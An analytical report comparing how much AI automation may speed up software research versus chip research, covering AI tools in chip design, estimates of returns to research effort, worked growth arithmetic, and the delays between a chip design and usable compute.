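Circuit design turns a chip's architecture into logic. Nvidia engineers trained a program by trial and error to design adders, the circuits that add numbers, and reported in 2022 that its 64-bit adders took up 25% less area than those from a leading commercial tool at the same speed. Nvidia's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. Adders and similar circuits are a small part of the chip, which has 80 billion transistors.

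Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is useful for comparing the two loops because Google has tried it on both. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). On the hardware side, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, Google's own AI chip, but the gain was limited because a later step in the design software had independently found the same saving. On the software side, it made a core routine for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also cut the engineering time for this kind of optimisation from months to days.

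Verification engineers check that a chip design does what it should before anyone pays to manufacture it. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, only 14% of chip projects got fully working silicon on the first attempt. Language models could help by writing tests and finding bugs, but those of early 2025 were not very good at it. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), by Nvidia's Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, contains 783 design and verification tasks involving Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The best model solved no more than 34% of the code-writing tasks on its first try, and verification was among the harder categories. Later models are probably much better. In February 2026, the design-software company Cadence claimed that its ChipStack agent made some design and verification work up to ten times as productive, but a vendor's "up to" figure for selected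 tasks is poor evidence of the average gain across a project.

### Layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known and most disputed AI result in chip design is in layout. Engineers place large blocks, mostly memory, so that the wires between them are short and the chip can run fast without using too much power. Google's AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time and learns from a score that reflects wire length and crowding. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021) that in under six hours it could produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google said in 2024 that it had used the system in three generations of TPU, and that in the latest one AlphaChip placed 25 blocks with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in the human layouts.

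Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the method independently in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, an older optimisation method, often did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, which sells design software, also argued that the original paper had not shown an advantage over existing methods.

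Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not trained the system on earlier chips before testing it, although learning from experience was central to the method, and had used far less computation than the original work. The chips in the test also came from older manufacturing processes. These are serious objections to the independent test, but outsiders can't rerun the comparison on Google's TPUs because the designs are secret. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, but much weaker evidence that it beats the best commercial tools. Even if Google's figure of 6.2% shorter wires is right, it does not mean the chip is 6.2% better value.

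Nvidia's NVCell automates a narrower part of layout, and its labour savings are clearer. Chip designers build circuits from a library of small standard cells, which they must redo for each new manufacturing process. Ren and Fojtik reported in *NVCell* (2021) that their program matched or beat human layouts on area for more than 90% of the simpler cells in one library. According to Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, redoing a library used to take ten people most of a year, and the program could do nearly all of it in a few days. But if developing a chip takes 1,000 engineer-years, saving ten of them cuts the labour by only 1%.

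### Process development and manufacturing

Process engineers look for the settings, such as gas flows, temperatures and power, that etch or deposit material to the right shape. Each test can use up a wafer and time on expensive equipment. *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development* (Kanarik et al., 2023) compared engineers with algorithms in a competition on a simulated etching process. The algorithms rarely beat the best engineer when they started from scratch. When the best engineer did the early work and an algorithm did the fine-tuning, reaching the target cost about half as much as when the engineer worked alone. This is one of the few results that compare AI with experts on the cost of the research itself, but it covers only one simulated step, and a modern process has hundreds.

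Chipmakers also have to calculate the patterns on the masks they use to print circuits, correcting for the way light bends. Nvidia claimed in 2023 that its cuLitho software did this up to 40 times as fast on its processors as on conventional ones, and TSMC later began using it in production. Most of that gain comes from faster hardware rather than from AI taking over an engineer's task. Nvidia said in 2024 that adding generative AI roughly doubled the speed again.

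Chip factories use machine learning to help sort defects in inspection images and predict when equipment will need repair. This can raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, which lowers the cost of each chip. Manufacturers keep detailed yield data private, so it is hard to estimate how much of an improvement comes from AI.

### Comparing the two fields

Most of these chip results measure improvements to a circuit or savings on a task, while the hardware loop depends on how much AI speeds up the whole field. A smaller adder improves one generation of chips, but AI raises the rate of progress only if it keeps finding improvements that engineers would have found later or not at all. None of the chip studies measures how much sooner AI let a company finish a new generation of chips.

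Current evidence suggests that AI speeds up software research more than chip research, but these studies do not show how large the gap is. The chip results cannot be added up to estimate it, because they use different units and leave out most of the work. The reported chip gains are small, but this is weak evidence that the total effect is small, since companies have little reason to publish how much faster they now develop chips.

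| Field | Automation share | Measured speedup | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026 and wrote more than 80% of merged code in May. Neither figure is a direct measure of f. | About twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks at Anthropic in October 2026, with 1.3 to 3 plausible. About 1.7 of this is due to AI if the 80% attribution is right. | Moderate for the acceleration and weak for its cause. One company, checkable tasks and heavy redactions. |
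| Chip research | No figure for the field. AI does most of a few narrow tasks, such as laying out simple standard cells. | None for the field. About half the cost of tuning one simulated manufacturing step. | Weak. Mostly companies' results on their own tools, with AlphaChip's advantage in dispute. |

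## Returns to research effort in software and in chips

If AI doubled the amount of research on both algorithms and chips on the same day, software would gain much sooner, but chips would gain far more in the long run because new ideas in chip research have run out more slowly. Economists model both effects with the idea production function, which *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones.

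### The idea production function

dA/dt = v × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, here software efficiency or hardware price-performance, and dA/dt is how much it improves per year. R is research input. The constant v only sets the units.

The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as much research produces twice as much progress at that moment. At λ = 0.5 it produces only 1.41 times as much, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is the diminishing-returns parameter. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology, g:

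g = v × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant rate forever. If β is positive, growth slows as A rises unless research input rises too. With λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, so it requires twice as much at β = 1 and about 15% more at β = 0.2.

For g to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If research input grows at a rate n, that means λ × n = β × g, or

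g = (λ/β) × n = r × n

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. When research input grows 10% a year, a technology with r = 1 improves 10% a year in the long run, and one with r = 5 improves 50% a year. These are continuous (logarithmic) growth rates, so 69% a year means doubling every year.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r slightly differently, as the number of times a technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The two definitions agree when research grows steadily, because total past research then grows at the same rate as yearly research. But doubling this year's research does not immediately double the total, and how long the total takes to catch up matters a great deal when comparing the software and hardware loops.

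### Chips

Since g = r × n, dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it gives an easy estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. The best-known estimate for chips uses data from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

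The working-paper version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measures research output using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. To measure research input, it adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world between 1971 and 2014, then divides the total by the average earnings of male graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number grew 6.8% a year. Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5, or a β of about 0.2 if λ = 1.

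The answer depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried several other measures of research spending, and the last column below divides the 35% by each measure's growth rate.

| Research counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all 41 firms | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's spending weighted by its share of patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
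| Broad measure, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms counted at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is probably too low as an estimate for the whole field. Intel's research was only 0.4% of the industry total in 1971, so its budget grew from almost nothing while other firms were already doing most of the research. But the figure shows how much a narrow measure of inputs can lower r, which will matter for software, where some estimates count only one company's research.

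Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ = 1, partly because dividing by wages already allows for less talented researchers, who earn less. They also thought that researchers would duplicate each other's work less if their numbers rose gradually, and noted that economists don't agree on a value for λ. The assumption doesn't affect r when both series grow steadily, since the growth rates fix only the ratio λ/β, but it does affect how quickly a sudden increase in research produces results.

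More fundamentally, the chip data cannot be used to confirm that research effort drove the progress. The output series is a straight line by assumption, so it has no faster and slower years to compare with changes in research spending. Erdil and colleagues made that comparison using the paper's data for the whole US economy, where productivity does vary from year to year. They could not reject the possibility that λ was zero, meaning that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. Research input and productivity had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data gave about as much information about the separate values of λ and β as three independent years would have.

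Erdil and colleagues say a similar criticism applies to the paper's other cases. They also cite earlier critics who found that the result for Moore's law changes under other reasonable measures of research. Few people doubt that chip research improves chips, but the result means that belief in the equation rests mostly on prior reasoning. The estimate of 5 could also be far off if spending is a poor measure of the research that mattered.

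### From transistor counts to AI chips

The hardware loop depends on computation per dollar, which transistors per chip measure imperfectly. Transistor counts can overstate progress because a manufacturer can fit more transistors by making a larger chip that costs more. They can also understate it because AI chips have gained from changes that need few extra transistors, such as doing arithmetic with less precise numbers.

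More direct estimates fall in the same range. Forethought reports an earlier estimate by Tom Davidson that used the cost of computing power instead of transistor counts. Each doubling of total research spending halved that cost about seven times for computing hardware in general, and about five times for graphics processors, the chips AI mostly runs on, between 2006 and 2022. Forethought warns that both figures may be somewhat too high.

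Recent progress in AI chips also fits the Moore's law rate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a continuously compounded rate of 37% a year for chips in their 2026 model, which equals a 45% gain each year. That is close to the 49% a year that Epoch AI reports for performance per dollar since 2023.

This supports the growth rate but is weak evidence about r, because the research series ends in 2014. If research on AI chips has grown faster since then, the same progress implies lower returns. With price-performance growing at a continuous 40% a year, research growth of 8% a year would imply an r of 5, but research growth of 16% would imply 2.5. The boom in AI chips makes faster research growth likely, and a new research series would be the most useful check on the estimate. An r of 5 is a reasonable central value, but I think 2.5 is a plausible lower one.

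### Software

The central estimate of returns to research effort in software is about 1, but researchers disagree about it more than they do about chips. They have far less data on software, because AI software has no equivalent of the 40-year record of transistor counts.

Computer chess has one of the better records of software progress. The developers of the open-source chess program Stockfish have published its playing strength since 2013, and Erdil and colleagues converted gains in strength into software efficiency. They counted a gain of about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency, because doubling the computation of an unchanged program raises its rating by about that much. Stockfish's strength jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, so Erdil and colleagues used statistical models that allow for jumps. A smooth model would produce biased estimates.

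In other areas of AI software the data were sparse, so Epoch AI used Bayesian methods, which start from a broad prior guess and update it on a few observations. Forethought collects Epoch AI's estimates.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | Long record of a single program |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | Less relevant to modern AI |
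| Image recognition | 1.4 | 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Efficiency in using training data, not compute |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | Less relevant to modern AI |

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues used a value of about 1 for returns to software research effort in their 2026 model. The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to AI models, and its range runs from clearly below 1 to clearly above it. It uses the number of researchers in the field as the input and training efficiency as the output.

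Forethought also estimates an r of 4 for algorithms in general, based on the efficiency of the median class of algorithms improving 28% a year on large problems while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew about 7% a year. I would give this estimate little weight. Jobs and degrees measure the size of an industry, and few programmers work on improving known algorithms. Close to half of the classes also barely improved, so the median may be a poor guide to any particular field.

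In 2025, Epoch AI estimated r for language models in two ways. The first used the number of published papers as the research input. Its central estimates for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning ranged from about 1.2 to 1.8, with language models the highest. Paper counts miss most of the engineering work inside AI companies. They also miss ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which researchers first developed for image recognition.

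The second method used data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 130% a year and its staff at about 85%. Epoch AI guessed that compute accounted for two thirds of the cost of research and weighted the growth rates accordingly, which puts growth in research input at about 115% a year (0.67 × 130% + 0.33 × 85%). Software efficiency grew by about 110% a year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

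That estimate counts only one company's research but credits it with progress that also drew on work by academics and competitors. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so a wider measure of inputs would give a higher r, just as moving from Intel to the whole semiconductor industry doubled the estimate for chips. It may therefore be fairest to compare estimates with the same scope. Counting a single company gives about 2.6 for chips and 1 for software, and counting a whole field gives about 5 for chips and between 1 and 2 for software. Chips have the higher r in both cases, by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 5.

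### The correction for experiment compute

Epoch AI then divided all of its estimates by three. During a software loop, AI adds thinking to research but the number of chips stays the same, so the compute available for experiments does not grow as it did in the past. If two thirds of research input comes from compute, doubling the amount of thinking raises research input by only 2^(1/3), or 26%. The relevant value for the loop is therefore r/3, and the range of 1.2 to 1.8 becomes 0.4 to 0.6.

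The full r would still apply if thinking and experiment compute both doubled. The corrected figure of 0.4 reflects how much of the research input AI can raise by itself, and chip research needs an equivalent correction. If physical equipment has a 30% share in chip research, as Davidson assumes, the correction lowers an r of 5 to 3.5. Correcting only the software figure would overstate the gap between the fields. Correcting both still widens the gap, because compute has a bigger share in software research than equipment has in chip research.

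The size of the correction is uncertain because it relies on a Cobb-Douglas formula and on the assumption that compute's share of spending equals its importance to research. The formula leaves out bottlenecks, so the correction may be too small. It could also be too large, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which lets a fixed set of chips run more experiments over time.

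### Whether past returns will last

Forethought gives several reasons why the historical figures for software might be too low. Efficiency measures miss improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, which multiply the gains from better training algorithms. They also miss new capabilities that the older model could not have gained with any amount of extra compute. Forethought thinks correcting for each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, so it puts r at 1 to 4 before considering compute.

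It then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world in which compute stops growing, partly because of the limit on experiments and partly because some software gains, such as those from the transformer, depend on scale. Growing compute may have kept making easy discoveries possible at scales nobody had explored, and this would stop if the number of chips were fixed.

By this argument, software returns should also hold up better if chip research speeds up too, because better chips would make new scales possible. The idea production function leaves out that link because it treats the two fields as separate.

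For chips, the main worry is that a single value of r covers more than 40 years. Bloom and colleagues took the growth in transistor counts as a constant 35% a year, though they acknowledged claims that it had recently slowed. A slowdown would mean that recent returns were lower than the average. Transistors can shrink only so far, and in both chips and software r must eventually fall to zero at the physical limits, but the historical record does not show how near those limits are.

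The equation is also unreliable for very large changes in research input. Jones wrote it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It sets no upper limit on how much research can happen at once, so at λ = 1 a million-fold increase in input would make progress a million times faster, even though real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation is more believable for partial automation, where AI might double or triple research input, than for the period after full automation. But even doubling chip research within a year or two would be far outside the range of the data, since the industry's research grew at 6.8% a year and took about ten years to double.

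### Why software improves faster with lower returns

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a growth rate of 110% a year for software, about three times their figure for chips. The rate is logarithmic (ln 3 ≈ 1.10), so software improves threefold each year rather than slightly more than doubling.

It may seem odd that the field with lower returns improves faster. The explanation is that research input has grown much faster in software, by about 110% a year compared with 7.4% for chips. Multiplying each rate by the returns gives

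software: g = 1 × 110% = 110% a year

chips: g = 5 × 7.4% = 37% a year

AI companies have roughly tripled their research input every year, while the chip industry has taken about nine years to double its own. If software research input had grown at the chip industry's pace, software would be improving only 7.4% a year in the long run.

High past growth is therefore weak evidence of strong returns, and software progress depends much more than chip progress on continued growth in research input. If research input in both fields stopped growing today, then with λ = 1 the growth rate after t years would be g/(1 + n × t). Software progress would fall to half its present speed in about 11 months, while chip progress would take 13.5 years to slow that much. Before AI can accelerate software research, it has to make up for any slowdown in hiring and in buying compute for experiments.

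### Doubling research input in both fields

Combining the growth rates and returns shows what an equal boost from AI would do in each field. The figures below are illustrative arithmetic, not published estimates.

Suppose that research input doubles once and then stays at twice its previous trend, that λ = 1, and that every result reaches users immediately. The last assumption favours chips, since new chips take time to make and to replace old ones. The example also leaves out the feedback loop, so better technology does not add to research input.

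When λ = 1, total past research determines the level of the technology. If research input has been growing at a rate n for a long time, that total equals 1/n years of research at today's pace. This is 1/1.1 years, or about 11 months, for software and 1/0.074 years, or about 13.5 years, for chips. Doubling research input for a year therefore raises the software total by a large fraction and the chip total by a small one.

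After t years of doubled input, the total is 2 − e^(−nt) times what it would have been on the old trend. The level of the technology is proportional to the total raised to the power r, so the gain over trend is

gain = (2 − e^(−nt))^r

| Years after the doubling | Software (r = 1, n = 110%) | Chips (r = 5, n = 7.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.85 |
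| 10 | 2.00 | 8.19 |
| Limit | 2 | 32 |

When research effort doubles in both fields, software gains more than chips for almost exactly two years. Its gain then stops at a factor of two, while the gain from chips keeps building for decades. Both fields at first progress at twice their old speed, and software's early gain is larger because it was already progressing faster. The boost then fades as research gets harder. Progress slows to 1.5 times its old speed after about four months in software and after five and a half years in chips.

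The doubled pace in chips also makes the later rows hard to believe. They require the equation to hold for decades with the same r, and a 32-fold gain on top of an already exponential trend would bring chips much closer to their physical limits. The first three rows are more useful for comparing the loops under partial automation.

The two-year lead depends on the estimates of r. Suppose r is 1.5 for software and 2.5 for chips, roughly the image-recognition estimate and the Intel-only estimate. To match observed growth rates, r × n must still equal 110% for software and 37% for chips, so research input must have grown 73% a year in software and 14.8% in chips.

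| Assumptions | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | Limit | Years software leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, r = 1.5, n = 73% | 1.87 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 2.83 | about 4.7 |
| Chips, r = 2.5, n = 14.8% | 1.38 | 1.77 | 2.15 | 5.66 | |
| Software, r = 1.5, n = 110% | 2.15 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.83 | about 9.8 |
| Chips, r = 2.5, n = 7.4% | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 5.66 | |

The last two rows keep the original growth in research input and let the rates of progress change. Software's lead then lasts almost ten years, but this implies progress of 165% a year in software and 18.5% in chips. These do not match the observed rates, so the figure of 4.7 years is the better test of the estimates.

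Lowering the returns to software has a smaller effect. If r is 0.8, the chess figure, and research input grows fast enough to keep software progress at 110% a year, software still leads for about a year and a half. Software leads at first for any plausible r because the early gain depends on the previous rate of progress, which researchers know much better than they know r.

At λ = 0.5, doubling research input makes progress only 1.41 times as fast at first in both fields. With r still at 1 for software and 5 for chips, software gains a factor of 1.38 after one year and chips a factor of 1.16, and software stays ahead for nearly five years. Duplicated work delays the gains in both fields, but it reduces them more for chips in the short term because chips' advantage takes time to build.

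In practice, AI probably speeds up software research more than chip research. If AI doubled research input in software but raised it by only 20% in chips, the chip gain would take about 18 years to overtake the software gain. The example can also be turned around, to ask how much AI would have to raise chip research to match a doubling in software:

| Years after the increase | Increase in chip research that matches a doubling in software |
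|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5-fold |
| 2 | 2.0-fold |
| 3 | 1.7-fold |
| 10 | 1.3-fold |

Over one year, AI would have to help chip research much more than software research for the gains to be equal. Over ten years, raising chip research by about 30% would be enough to make them equal. Whether chip research benefits from the longer period in practice depends on how long partial automation lasts and how quickly a better chip design becomes computation that AI companies can use.

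## Delays between a research result and usable compute

The two-year lead for software in the doubled-input example assumes that every result reaches users immediately. In practice, a company can deploy a more efficient way of running a model across all its chips within weeks, while a better chip design takes a year or more to reach its first customers.

### From a software result to a better model

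Suppose an engineer finds a way to run a model with half the memory per request. Over the next days to weeks, the company checks that the answers are as good as before, tries the new code on part of its traffic and then switches over the rest.

Post-training methods take longer. They refine a model after the main training run, for example through graded practice on coding tasks. The company has to run the extra training and check that the model has not become worse at something else, which usually takes weeks to months. But Davidson and colleagues, in their work on types of intelligence explosion, think a company could implement and test some improvements in a day. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected post-training improvements were equivalent to a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in effective compute.

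A better pretraining method changes the main training run, so researchers have to wait for the next run to use it. A run takes about three months. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to the news site Transformer. If researchers find a method just after a run has started, they may wait three months for the chips to come free and another three for the next run to finish.

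The largest training runs happen less often. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, reports that developers trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022 and its successors on about 100,000 better chips in 2024, and that a site with 400,000 to 500,000 still better chips was due in 2026. A pretraining method that helps only at a larger scale therefore has to wait for new data centres, so the software loop is subject to some of the same delays as hardware.

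The delay differs between the efficiency and capability gains that Tadepalli distinguishes. Running a model more cheaply adds AI labour within weeks, but a company usually needs new post-training or a new model for AI to take over tasks it could not do before.

### From a chip design to a running chip

Suppose a chip architect finds an arrangement of arithmetic units and memory that does 1.4 times as much computation for the same money. Once the design is finished, engineers send it to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory makes the first working samples, called first silicon.

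*Beyond the Fab*, an anonymous Silicon Forward trade article that cites the chipmaker Renesas, gives 16 to 18 weeks for making the wafers and another 8 to 10 for packaging and final testing. Renesas mostly makes chips for cars and industry. AI chips have more layers, so they probably take longer, although a factory can rush a small batch of samples.

If the samples have a serious fault, the engineers fix the design and repeat at least part of this process. Few projects produce a fully working chip on the first attempt, though software can work around some faults. Volume production then takes about another six months. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory and a packaging line that joins them to the processor, and a shortage of either can delay processors that are otherwise finished.

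Buyers of AI chips still have to install them and connect them to power, cooling and a network. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a lag of one or two quarters between sale and operation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year reported that it happened "within weeks". By the end of 2025, customers had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. With a lag of one quarter, about 16 million of these were running, and with two quarters about 12 million, so 20% to 40% of all the AI compute ever sold was not yet in use.

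Together, these stages take roughly 12 to 15 months from tape-out to a running chip if the first samples work. Training a new model on the chips takes several more months. Alderson estimates in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that Anthropic and Google probably trained Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, both released in late 2025, on chips installed by 2024.

Data centres take one to two years to build, but they add less than that to the delay because a building already under construction can usually take whichever chips are on sale when it opens. Data centres delay the use of a better chip mainly when finished chips have to wait for electricity.

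### New processes and new factories

Some improvements require changes to the factory as well as a new design. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay for Epoch AI, Second and Ho (2025) estimate that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years. ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then has to install them and raise its yields. The estimate is for adding capacity, and a new process also needs years of research before anyone orders the machines.

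A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to complete. Second and Ho put construction of TSMC's Arizona plant at about three years, and permits and planning come before that. A large enough expansion would also need more lithography machines than ASML can build, so ASML and its suppliers would have to expand their own factories first.

| Result | What has to happen | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
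| Cheaper way to run a model | Tests and a gradual rollout | Days to weeks |
| Post-training method | Extra training and tests | Weeks to months |
| Pretraining method | Wait for the next main run, then train | Three to six months, or longer if it needs a bigger data centre |
| Chip design on an existing process | First silicon, volume production, packaging, installation | 12 to 15 months after tape-out |
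| Improvement that needs new equipment | Delivery, installation and ramp-up | About two years |
| Improvement that needs a new factory | Permits, construction and ramp-up | Four to five years |

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

A better chip helps only as companies buy it, and they keep running their old chips in the meantime. OpenAI, for example, mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The delay before a better chip matters therefore depends on how fast the total stock of compute grows.

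If the stock grows by a factor G each year and nobody retires old chips, the share of it that is less than a year old is 1 − 1/G. Suppose every chip sold from today has q times the price-performance it would otherwise have had. After t years, the whole stock is larger than it would have been by a factor of

q − (q − 1)/G^t

| Growth of the stock per year | Share less than a year old | Gain after 1 year (q = 1.4) | Gain after 2 years (q = 1.4) |
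|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 67% | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 1.2-fold | 17% | 1.07 | 1.12 |

Current growth is near the top of this table. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, using a slightly different measure, puts growth at 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At those rates, companies get more than half the benefit of a better chip within a year of its release, and most of the rest in the second year.

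Actual turnover is somewhat slower because factories take time to switch over. Nvidia's Blackwell chips began selling in volume around the start of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Blackwell systems accounted for about four fifths of spending on AI chips and the previous generation, Hopper, for about 1%, according to Epoch AI's sales data. Blackwell made up half of the stock's peak computing power by mid-2026, about 18 months after volume sales began. The formula implies about nine months if every chip sold from the start had been a Blackwell.

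Newer chips have a larger advantage when running AI agents, which depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for such work in mid-2026, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That worldwide capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The estimate comes from a model of chip performance, and in a test with one AI model, the best Blackwell system reached only about half of its predicted speed. Still, AI systems that do research are agents, so the compute that matters most for AI labour probably turns over faster than the stock as a whole.

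### The one-year delay in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy includes two separate delays. Davidson assumes that a new chip design takes one year to reach commercial release. The design then spreads gradually, because the model counts the chips produced each year separately from the total stock. Davidson's range for the first delay runs from zero, for designs that existing factories can print almost immediately, to 2.5 years, for improvements that need a new factory.

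In an online discussion of the model, a reader objected that building a new factory could take much longer if hardware improved quickly, since the companies that make its machines might need new factories too. Davidson agreed, and replied that the one-year figure was an average over improvements that do and do not need new factories. He also agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

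The average delay depends on how many improvements fall into each group. With Davidson's extremes of zero and 2.5 years, an average of one year implies that 40% of improvements need a new factory. If the other 60% take a year, about the total of the stages above, and the 40% need only new equipment, the average rises to 1.4 years. If the 40% need new factories that take 4.5 years, it rises to 2.4. One year looks reasonable for new designs alone but too short as an average over all chip research.

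Davidson's model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it. He expected this delay to be small in AI research and chip production because neither deals directly with the public. His final estimate of the time from 20% to 100% automation was still about 30% longer than the model's, partly to allow for such delays.

### Will longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

If the stock of AI chips grew more slowly, better chips would take longer to spread. Second and Ho argue that growth will slow because bigger projects take longer to finish. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. Investors will not commit hundreds of billions of dollars until they see a return on the previous investment, so each delay also postpones the next investment.

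By one estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in 2025, a rate that would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The estimated increase in lead times would delay that to about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, and it might be half as large as estimated. A company could also keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

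There is little sign of the slowdown so far. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, and as of November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the company's compute spending was growing threefold a year. OpenAI is a poor test, though, because it can grow faster than the industry by taking chips that other companies would have used.

Worldwide chip sales are a better test. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

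A slowdown shows up in construction data before it shows up in chip sales. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports from satellite images that US developers started work on 28% less data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. October was then the second-biggest month on record. About 58 gigawatts are under construction and 65 are already operating, so operating capacity can keep growing for the next year or two whatever happens to new projects. Second and Ho's argument is mainly about larger scales than this, and a year is too short to reject it.

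A slowdown would delay the benefits of better chips, but it could also slow software progress. AI companies would have less new compute for experiments, which Second and Ho expect to make new algorithms harder to find.

### How long software's lead lasts

The doubled-input example can be extended by adding a fixed delay before the gains from chip research arrive. Research input still doubles in both fields on the same day, with r = 1 for software and r = 5 for chips. Software's gain is 1.96 after three years and 2.00 after five.

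| Delay for chips | Software leads for | Chip gain after 3 years | Chip gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| 6 months | 2.6 years | 2.18 | 3.48 |
| 1 year | 3.1 years | 1.90 | 3.13 |
| 2 years | 4.2 years | 1.41 | 2.48 |
| 3 years | 5.2 years | none | 1.90 |
| 5 years | 7.2 years | none | none |

With a two-year delay, software stays ahead for a little over four years instead of two. Each extra year of delay keeps software ahead for about another year, because software has made nearly all of its gains by then and the gains from chips start later.

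A fixed two-year delay is a fair approximation of current conditions. If new designs take one year to reach the market and then spread through a stock of compute that grows 2.6-fold a year, software leads for about 4.1 years, almost the same as with the fixed delay. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the lead would be about five years, and at 1.2-fold a little over six. Large changes in the growth of compute therefore change the lead by only a year or two.

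The returns to research matter about as much. With the alternative values used earlier (1.5 for software and 2.5 for chips), software led for 4.7 years when there was no delay. A two-year delay raises this to about 6.9 years.

Adding a delay for software changes less. If its gains arrive three months late, the gain after one year is 1.56 instead of 1.67, and chips overtake at almost the same time as without the delay.

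These figures don't account for delays recurring in every round of feedback. A better chip has to be running before AI can use it to help design the next one. If a hardware round takes two and a half years and a software round takes six months, five years of partial automation allow two hardware rounds and ten software rounds. Each hardware round may achieve more, but hardware gains compound over far fewer rounds.

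### Could AI shorten the delays?

The design stage is the easiest place for AI to save time. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, says that design problems that used to take weeks to fix, or a quarter in hard cases, now often take days. Chen thinks development cycles could shrink to a third of their present length. This is an impression from project reviews, so it is weak evidence of the average time saved.

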